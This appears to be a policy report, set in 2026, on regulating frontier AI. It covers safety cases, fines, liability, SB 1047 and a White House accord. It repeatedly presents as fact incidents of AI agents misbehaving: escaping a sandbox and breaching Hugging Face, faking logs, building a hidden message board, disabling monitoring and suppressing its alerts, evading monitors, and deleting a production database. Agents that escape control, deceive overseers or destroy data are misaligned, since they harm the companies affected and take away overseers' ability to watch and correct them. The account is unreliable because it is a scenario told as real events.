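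This evidence shows that embedded evaluators can find faults, but it does not show that none remain. The tester examined only a subset of Anthropic's systems. Evaluators also need the company's consent for such access, and the company can restrict it, as OpenAI did with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. An embedded evaluator with no power to delay a release must rely on managers to act on the findings.

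### What can a safety case show?

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The EU Code requires a similar document, the Model Report.

For frontier AI, Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments that a safety case can use. The recent evidence creates problems for all of them.

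- **Inability:** the model lacks the capability to cause serious harm. This argument fails if the model hid its abilities during testing, and it becomes unavailable as models improve. OpenAI can't use it for cyberattacks by Astra, which it rates as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability.
- **Control:** safeguards would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it. This argument depends on monitors that Astra could sometimes evade when testers told it to.
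- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to try. This argument relies on tests of behaviour, which the model may recognise.

A developer can combine the three arguments, so that one holds if another fails. This works less well if they share a weakness. For example, if a model's reasoning is hard to read, the argument from control is weaker, and it is harder to notice that the argument from alignment is wrong.

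OpenAI has begun to use safety cases but admits they have limits. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling them an "aspirational north star" in September. The company doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. It also acknowledged that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

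OpenAI's strongest evidence is for the argument from control. It ran its improved monitoring on a simulation of the July break-in, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* also describes a real escape in September, which the monitors flagged within 15 minutes and a person began to review three minutes later. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which built the new system knowing what had happened in July. The September case is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the model would do.

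The parts of a safety case that don't depend on the model's character may be the easiest to check. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers understand models' capabilities and tendencies too poorly to rely on them. They would focus on where people use a system, what tools it has and what it is allowed to do, and would give it only the permissions its task requires. An inspector can confirm that an agent can't delete a database much more easily than that it won't try to. The July break-in shows the limit of this approach, since OpenAI had given its agents no internet access and they found a way to get it.

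It is also unclear whether the law would make OpenAI keep to its safety cases. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and EU rules, and noted that its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new framework applies its risk process to models the company has released and, "in some cases", to internal use. If safety cases remain outside the new framework, OpenAI could probably drop them without breaking SB 53, as long as it didn't mislead anyone about doing so.

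### False assurance and the example of aviation

Weak tests could do more harm than no tests if people trust the results too much. Suppose that customers who have no test result keep an agent away from their most important systems, so a dangerous agent causes serious damage in 20% of cases. Customers who trust a pass give the agent more access, and the figure rises to 40%. With the same assumptions as before, the chance that an agent is dangerous and causes serious damage is:

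| Situation | Calculation | Chance of serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| No test, cautious customers | 10% × 20% | 2.0% |
| Passed the better test, trusting customers | 4.5% × 40% | 1.8% |
| Passed the weaker test, trusting customers | 8.6% × 40% | 3.4% |

Extra trust cancels most of the benefit of the better test, and with the weaker test it leaves customers worse off than if nobody had tested the model. There is no direct evidence yet that AI laws have had this effect, but it is plausible, because Bollinger and colleagues report that operators check agents less carefully once the agents prove useful.

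Disclosure can also counter false assurance. OpenAI's warning about Astra's reasoning gave customers and officials a reason to be more careful. The danger is greatest when the public hears that a developer complies with the law but not how little the law required it to show.

Defenders of process rules reply that such rules have made other dangerous industries safer, above all aviation. Flying has become much safer over the decades, but aircraft, navigation and pilot training improved over the same period, so the trend alone can't show how much the process rules contributed. Stelling and colleagues justify borrowing their grading criteria from such industries by pointing out that these industries have managed risks for decades. That is a reasonable argument from experience, but it doesn't measure what the rules achieved.

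In addition to process rules, aviation has a maximum rate of catastrophic failure and independent accident investigators. Engineers can test parts against that rate with some confidence because a wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. The comparison therefore supports process rules that come with a measurable target and outside investigation, and frontier AI laws mostly have neither.

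Stelling and colleagues give further reasons why the lesson may not carry over. Aviation became safer largely by learning from its accidents, but some AI accidents could be irreversible or global. AI capabilities may also improve before safeguards exist, models might hide what they can do, and competition pushes companies to hurry. These objections are strongest for the worst cases. In milder cases, AI developers can learn from accidents as aviation did. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in and rebuilt its monitoring, but it could do so only because the damage was small enough to recover from.

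## Is enforcement strong enough to change a developer's choices?

A developer that finds a safety rule inconvenient can compare the cost of obeying it with the likely cost of breaking it. In the simplest model of deterrence, a fine changes the developer's choice only if:

chance of being caught and fined × size of the fine > gain from breaking the rule

Large fines do little if officials rarely find violations, and good inspectors do little if the fine is trivial.

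### How large are the fines?

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm note *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2025). A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much in about 13 minutes. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the same developer, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

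These figures are illustrative. The EU limit is based on the previous financial year, so it lags behind the revenue of fast-growing companies. If the developer's revenue had just doubled from $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

Suppose the developer could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model early, without finishing the tests its framework promises.

| Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it | Chance of the maximum fine needed to outweigh the gain |
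|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | 13 minutes | Even certainty isn't enough |
| EU, on turnover of $40 billion: $1.2 billion | 11 days | Over 8% |
| EU, on turnover of $20 billion: $600 million | 5.5 days | Over 17% |

California's attorney general could allege several violations, but 100 violations at the maximum penalty would be needed to match the developer's gain. The EU's maximum fine is large enough in principle, but authorities seldom impose the maximum. If the developer expected a fine of $300 million, the chance of being fined would have to exceed one in three to outweigh the gain.

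The model leaves out people's wish to obey the law and the embarrassment of being caught breaking it, so a small fine can have more effect than the table suggests. It also applies only to violations, so a developer that releases a risky AI model without breaking any rule faces no fine.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had five main powers over developers of general-purpose models:

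- to demand documents and information
- to evaluate a model, and to require access to it for that purpose
- to require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a systemic risk
- to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- to impose fines, including for false answers or a refusal to give access

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if a developer's documents are insufficient, the Office can then evaluate the model itself.

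A developer's chance of being caught depends partly on how many people are checking for violations. In July, the Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to AI safety, the Office would have 76 people working on it, fewer than the 100 that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted.

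Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models. That would make its size less of a problem. If there are 5 to 15 such companies, a safety team of 38 has roughly three to eight people for each. But those people have to assess models built by thousands of engineers, and they need access to the models to do so. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The new powers should help, because a developer that refuses access now risks a fine.

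### What the AI Office has done

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, according to Mondaq. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It sent a separate set of requests, about transparency and copyright, to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so a good part of its first effort had nothing to do with loss of control.

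*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily provided documents after their agents' break-ins, but that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. These may be the same requests as the August set, since they cover the same subjects.

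By early December, the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, orders to reduce a risk or fines under its new powers. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a case that begins with questions could still end in a penalty. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year, as they did under the EU's privacy law.

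Touzet argues that the first three to six months will probably shape enforcement for years. Developers deciding today how carefully to test a model have not seen the Office punish anyone. They also know that a large fine would create political problems for the EU. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

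### Enforcement in the United States

In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services receives the developers' reports, and its one known decision on a major incident was that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in. There is no public record of a fine under SB 53 in its first eleven months.

Attorney General Bonta has done more. By the end of September he had opened a formal investigation of the break-in and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, accusing OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues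 OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, even a subpoena from the largest US state hasn't shown officials how many incidents there were.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation under the older laws on which the suit relies. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times larger, but there could be far more violations under the older laws, because California courts have sometimes counted one for each person a company misled. Counted that way, misleading 100,000 customers would bring a total penalty of $250 million.

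Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This would deter such practices by removing the gain. A court order to monitor agents and secure the test environments could matter even more, because it would require specific safeguards that SB 53 leaves to the developer.

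The suit uses OpenAI's own disclosures against the company, which may lead other developers to publish less. The complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A court could reduce this risk by lowering the penalty when a developer discloses problems early and completely.

A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports. Such an order would restrict development itself, which the AI Office may not be able to do before a model is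 on the market.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Axios reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It has led to no known complaint or order so far. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

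### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could also remove much of the state enforcement, because federal law can override state law on the same subject (pre-emption). Two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), trace the recent attempts, none of which has become a statute.

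| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, part of a budget bill | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds | No court ruling has struck down a frontier law |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | It remains a proposal to Congress |
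| July 2026 | An FTC policy statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | The FTC asked for comments on a draft |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on developers above 10^26 FLOP | Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it |

The administration has influenced states even without a statute. In February, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. A legislature that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write a weaker law, though these examples don't prove that federal pressure was decisive.

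The FRONTIER Act is the most direct threat to the state laws in this report. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue.

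The state laws remain in force for now, and Congress now seems unlikely to override them soon. In November, Democrats won both houses, and Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, proposed turning its ban into a minimum standard, so that state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and the Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

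The industry argues that pre-emption would make the rules consistent. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says conflicting requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is weaker for frontier laws, which apply to few companies and share much of their wording. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objects to freezing state laws for three years because that is "a lifetime in AI."

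A federal law with fines tied to revenue and a well-staffed inspectorate could deter developers better than three state laws with small fines, even if it pre-empted them. The danger is that Congress removes the state duties without providing a comparable penalty.

### Why liability works poorly for a catastrophe

Liability only partly solves the problem of small fines. A developer that causes more harm has to pay more, but it can't pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a court could order a company to pay more than its assets are worth, the company is to that extent "judgment-proof". It then has too little reason to prevent the largest losses, because other people would bear part of them.

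Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A safeguard costing $2 billion would halve that chance.

| Who decides | Expected loss the safeguard prevents | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion | Yes |
| The developer | 0.5% × $100 billion = $0.5 billion | No |

The developer would skip the safeguard even if it knew that a court would hold it fully liable. A negligence rule gives it a somewhat stronger incentive, because a company that takes due care owes nothing. Adding the safeguard would eliminate the developer's whole expected liability of $1 billion (1% × $100 billion), but that is only half of what the safeguard costs.

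The example also assumes that courts would still function and that victims could prove what happened. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. A fine for skipping a test avoids these problems because officials can impose it before any harm occurs, and a developer can afford to pay it. This is a good reason to have safety rules as well as liability, but only if the fines are large enough to change developers' choices.

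Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for the judgment-proof problem. If the developer had to carry $500 billion of cover, the safeguard would lower the insurer's expected payout by 0.5% × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion. An insurer that knew this could offer a discount larger than the safeguard's cost. The insurer would also have its own reasons to inspect the developer's work.

In reality, the insurer wouldn't know the chance of a catastrophe before or after the safeguard, because there is no record of such losses and no reliable test. It might guess at a premium or refuse to sell the policy. A single $500 billion payout is also probably more than the insurance market could cover. The usual compromise is to cap liability, as US law does for nuclear power. Operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but the public still bears the largest losses.

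Even small AI losses are hard to insure. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that to claim on its insurance, a company needs to show what its system was allowed to do, what it actually did, and that the policy covers the resulting loss. The paper describes a reported incident at PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the production database and its backups. The agent had instructions not to touch the production system, but no technical restriction prevented it. The paper gives little weight to a written prohibition like this as a limit on the system. Such evidence requirements could encourage companies to install technical restrictions and keep better logs. They would also make claims difficult in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where agents faked parts of their logs.

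Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money for compensation, but no company could set aside enough for the worst cases. Courts could also charge developers extra for small incidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an AI's escape causes $1 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. A court could add the expected catastrophic loss, $1 billion, while the developer can still pay. But the court would have very little evidence for estimating that chance, and the remedy does nothing if the first serious incident is the catastrophe.

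### Market access, customers and whistleblowers

The EU's power to keep a model off its market avoids the judgment-proof problem, because the Commission can use it before a catastrophe. A ban could also cost a developer more than a fine. If the developer with $40 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, a ban on all its models would cost it $8 billion a year in sales, and after 55 days the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine of $1.2 billion. Weijdema similarly thinks that an order to stop using a system until the company proves it complies could hurt more than a one-time penalty.

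The threat of a ban has limits. Many European companies rely on these models, so the Commission may hesitate to ban one. Even after a ban, the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it internally, where much of the risk arises. If it had published the model's weights, a recall couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

Whistleblowers can make fines more effective by raising the chance of detection. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a $1.2 billion fine has an expected cost of $60 million, less than the $100 million gain from an early release. If employees' reports raised the chance to 20%, the expected cost would be $240 million, and breaking the rule would no longer be profitable. Under SB 53, the fine would be $1 million per violation even if detection were certain.

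People with a professional connection to a developer, such as engineers and contractors, can use the AI Office's whistleblower channel. Officials can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are, according to Help Net Security. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain that the developer has broken its duties. The Office's general complaints tool is less useful here because it isn't anonymous and doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models.

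Concern about reputation can change a developer's behavior faster than any authority can. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, months before California sued. It later paused training when an agent got past several safeguards, though no regulator had ordered it to. It's hard to separate concern about reputation from concern about safety or future regulation, but the company clearly had reasons to act that didn't depend on a fine.

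Customers also have reason to demand agents that stay within their permissions, since any business that gives an agent access to its systems could be harmed. They put less pressure on a developer to prevent harm to others, and none over incidents they never hear about. If an agent disables its monitoring inside the developer's own systems, the developer loses no customers unless it discloses the incident or an employee reports it.

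## Would stricter rules reduce the risk further?

Better enforcement can only make developers do what the law already requires. A stricter law would require steps that current laws leave to the developer, such as building an off switch, letting someone else decide whether a model is safe enough, or waiting for permission to train it. In the United States, the strictest proposals have all failed or stalled.

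### What SB 1047 would have added

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It had no revenue test, so it would also have applied to well-funded start-ups with low sales.

Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to:

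- protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly
- write and follow a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown
- take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties

If the trained model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released it, or used it internally for anything except training, evaluation and complying with the law. Yearly independent audits would have begun in 2026, two years before those in Illinois.

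These duties would have closed a large loophole in SB 53, which lets a developer promise only that its managers will weigh the test results. SB 1047 would have required a protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check them. Even a developer that followed its protocol perfectly could have broken the law by releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk, and a court would have made the final decision on whether the risk was acceptable. But the bill didn't define "unreasonable", and the court would have had to rely on the same uncertain tests as the developer.

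The bill also gave officials a way to learn about developers they didn't know. Anyone operating a large computing cluster would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. This rule began at clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach the bill's threshold for models in under two weeks:

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

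At 40% of the cluster's capacity, training would take about a month. A developer renting machines of this size would have struggled to train a covered model without the operator knowing.

### Would an off switch have stopped the July break-in?

SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training, the model itself and every copy the developer controlled. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists three requirements for shutting off a rogue agent. Someone has to trace the harmful act to the agent, identify the hardware it runs on and who is responsible for it, and have a way to force that hardware to shut down.

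In July, OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it could presumably have managed the last two. But it traced the attack only after Hugging Face had stopped it, and being able to shut the agents down was no use until OpenAI knew what they were doing.

SB 1047's duty to write down the conditions for a shutdown might have helped more. When OpenAI's staff removed the agents' secret message board, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. A protocol that required a full shutdown after unauthorised communication between agents would have obliged staff to stop that model too. But the bill let each developer choose its own conditions, and OpenAI might not have thought of this one.

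### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom's best-known objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked whether a threshold should depend on cost and computing power at all, or on a system's actual risks (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was in a "high-risk environment" or made critical decisions (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Legal Dive quotes him demanding that any California law rest on "empirical evidence and science".

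A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the focus on large models can't have been enough by itself to cause the veto. The known break-ins of 2026 also mostly support that focus, since they involved agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. However, Harvard Magazine mentions that researchers have also caught Chinese-made agents using unauthorised credentials.

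The objection about high-risk environments has held up less well. OpenAI was only testing its models, so a law covering AI use in places such as hospitals and banks would not have applied. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* argued in 2024 that if developers may build dangerous systems, nobody can enforce limits on how people use them, "let alone on the systems themselves". The July break-in is a good example of a failure to limit the systems.

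Newsom's demand for evidence was reasonable in 2024, when AI agents had not yet broken into other companies. But his veto meant that California had no frontier AI law in force for the next 15 months. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers.

### Approval, suspension and bans

Under prior approval, an official decides whether a model is safe enough, as happens with new medicines. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would adopt part of this approach. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a developer that deployed such a model without taking part in the testing would be fined at least $1 million a day. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day,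 so it could afford the minimum fine for a long time.

The bill is less strict than drug approval because a developer has to take part in the testing but doesn't have to pass. Its ban also applies only to models released outside the company, as Kwon and Casper found.

Full approval would work only as well as the test behind it. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, an official who refused every model the better test flagged would still approve 40 dangerous ones. With the weaker test, which models can recognise, the official would refuse 45 safe models to stop 20 dangerous ones, and would approve the other 80 dangerous models.

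Approval before release would also have come too late to prevent the July escape, because the agents got out during the kind of test that an official would want to see. Approval before training would come too early for anyone to test the model, so the official would have to inspect the developer's security, monitoring and shutdown plans instead. This would be more like licensing a laboratory than approving a drug. However, an inspector can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet more easily than whether a model will behave safely.

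In June, the US government used export controls to suspend an Anthropic model without any AI law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited national security risks. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The episode shows that the government can act quickly, but Anthropic had no published safety standard to meet, and the public can't tell whether the models became safer before they returned. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

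Other proposals would ban the development of superintelligence or pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone could enforce such a pause without a clear definition. He asks whether the pause would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results.

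His question is harder to answer in 2026 because AI already writes most of the code at some developers. A broad definition would forbid their ordinary work, while a narrow one might permit everything short of full automation. Lawmakers could avoid the term and instead regulate what AI agents may do, for example by forbidding them to start a large training run or change their own monitoring without a person's approval. But reviewers who have only two minutes per change might still approve almost everything.

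Lorica is more open to a rule that developers must evaluate a model before using it to build the next one, though he wonders who would set the criteria. He is less convinced by proposals to require developers to release a model publicly for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Ordinary customers don't give a model access to a developer's training systems, so months of public use might reveal little about the risks of giving it that access.

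| Design | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Shutdown capability and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Government testing before deployment | Not passed; lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 |
| Approval before training | An inspection before a dangerous model can exist | Not required by any US frontier law |
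| Suspension under export controls | A quick way to take a released model out of use | Used in June 2026 and lifted within weeks |
| Pause on recursive self-improvement | A halt to one route to much more capable models | A proposal with no agreed definition |

### The case for waiting

Many people who take the risk seriously still oppose stricter rules for now. One reason is the California Report's warning about setting technical standards too early. But staff of a California State Assembly committee cautioned that if capabilities advance suddenly, a state that waited for stronger evidence could be unprepared or even unable to reduce the harm. The 2025 edition of the international safety report called the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence the "evidence dilemma".

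After 2026, lawmakers seem to know enough to require isolated test environments, monitoring of agents and a plan for stopping them. But they still know too little to prescribe a test of whether a model will behave well, because newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

Others prefer disclosure because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. John Bailey gives this reason in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), where he calls mandated transparency the right starting point. The history of chain-of-thought monitoring supports him. SB 1047 passed two weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the bill could hardly have required developers to monitor a model's chain of thought. If another law had required this a few months later, GPT-6 Astra would have made the method less reliable by September 2026.

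But this argument is against prescribing methods, and SB 1047 mostly prescribed results. Being able to shut a model down is as useful now as it was in 2024. Disclosure also did poorly in its hardest test, when California decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in.

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, among others, worries that strict rules protect incumbents. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.025% of revenue from a developer with $40 billion in sales but 10% from a start-up with $100 million. The burden looks smaller relative to the cost of training, however, because SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Prior approval threatens competition more, because a start-up may run out of money while waiting six months for an official's decision, and a large company can afford the wait.

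The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the premise that AI is unusually hard to control. In a 2025 essay, they describe it as a "normal technology", like electricity. *AI Policy and the Legal System*, a set of Harvard Law School lecture slides by Curl, summarises their view that AI changes society as people adopt it, not as soon as someone invents it, and that the outside world limits how powerful it can become. They think a catastrophic loss of control is unlikely, and would rather make society better able to limit damage and recover from it.

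The July incident supports their argument fairly well. Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and recovered, without help from OpenAI or any AI law. But the incident also showed that a company may have no idea what its agents are doing, and not every victim could defend itself so well. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists other harms that OpenAI admitted to, including its agents' leak of images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. Nobody can reliably recall a leaked image. Resilience also depends on defenders keeping up with the agents, which becomes less certain as the agents improve.

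Some strict rules would make society more resilient, so lawmakers don't have to choose between strict rules and resilience. A duty to monitor agents helps people notice an escape sooner, and a tested shutdown procedure limits the damage afterwards. The argument from resilience counts mainly against bans and approval requirements, which slow development without helping anyone recover.

### The White House Accord

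The current US alternative to stricter law is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the signed text's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are almost certainly two names for one document, because the articles describe the same date, signatories and contents. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

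The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways"
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work
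4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the process

The companies will also meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the document, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The accord goes further than the laws by naming the kind of failure that happened in July and covering training, a stage at which EU law may not apply. But none of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit, tell the government about an incident or hold back a model.

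Nothing in the accord is legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters AI companies should police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the approach and suggests the FTC could punish a company that breaks its promise, although a first offence usually brings no fine. A company could make the promise more enforceable by copying it into its SB 53 framework.

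Each company also picks its own auditor. Lorica compares this to credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while the banks selling them paid the fees. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards and has long experience of how they fail. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, warns in Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* (2026) against letting only a fixed list of organisations evaluate models, since members of the public might find problems that the experts miss. He suggests that a company could avoid liability for a reported problem by fixing it within 60 days.

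Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an option between the accord and a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that he wants an industry body modelled on FINRA, which supervises US stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. Such a body could update its standards faster than a legislature can amend a law, and it could impose real penalties. It would also let the largest developers help write the rules for their future competitors, so the worry about incumbents also applies to self-regulation.

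### Where scholars disagree

The break-in has divided legal scholars as well as politicians. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) reports on a November forum at Harvard Law School, where scholars discussed what the break-in revealed about how government should respond. Curl's slides group positions in the wider debate by whether people expect AI's effects to be good or bad and whether they think earlier technologies are a reliable guide to those effects.

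| | AI resembles earlier technologies | AI is unprecedented |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly good** | Normalists | Accelerationists |
| **Mostly bad** | Sceptics | Safetyists |

Safetyists have the clearest reason to want stricter rules against loss of control, because they think the worst cases may be severe and hard to reverse. But people who see AI as a normal technology don't all want less regulation. According to Farrar (2026) in *Harvard Expert*, Alexander Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, thinks governments should treat AI like other products and oversee how companies develop it. Governments already require safety tests before companies can sell cars, aircraft and medicines, so regulating AI the same way could be stricter than SB 53.

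Scholars also disagree about when the law should act. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026) that American law relies too much on lawsuits after something terrible has happened. She wants rules in place "before we need them". In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) sees an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, for the states to provide such rules unless Congress acts first.

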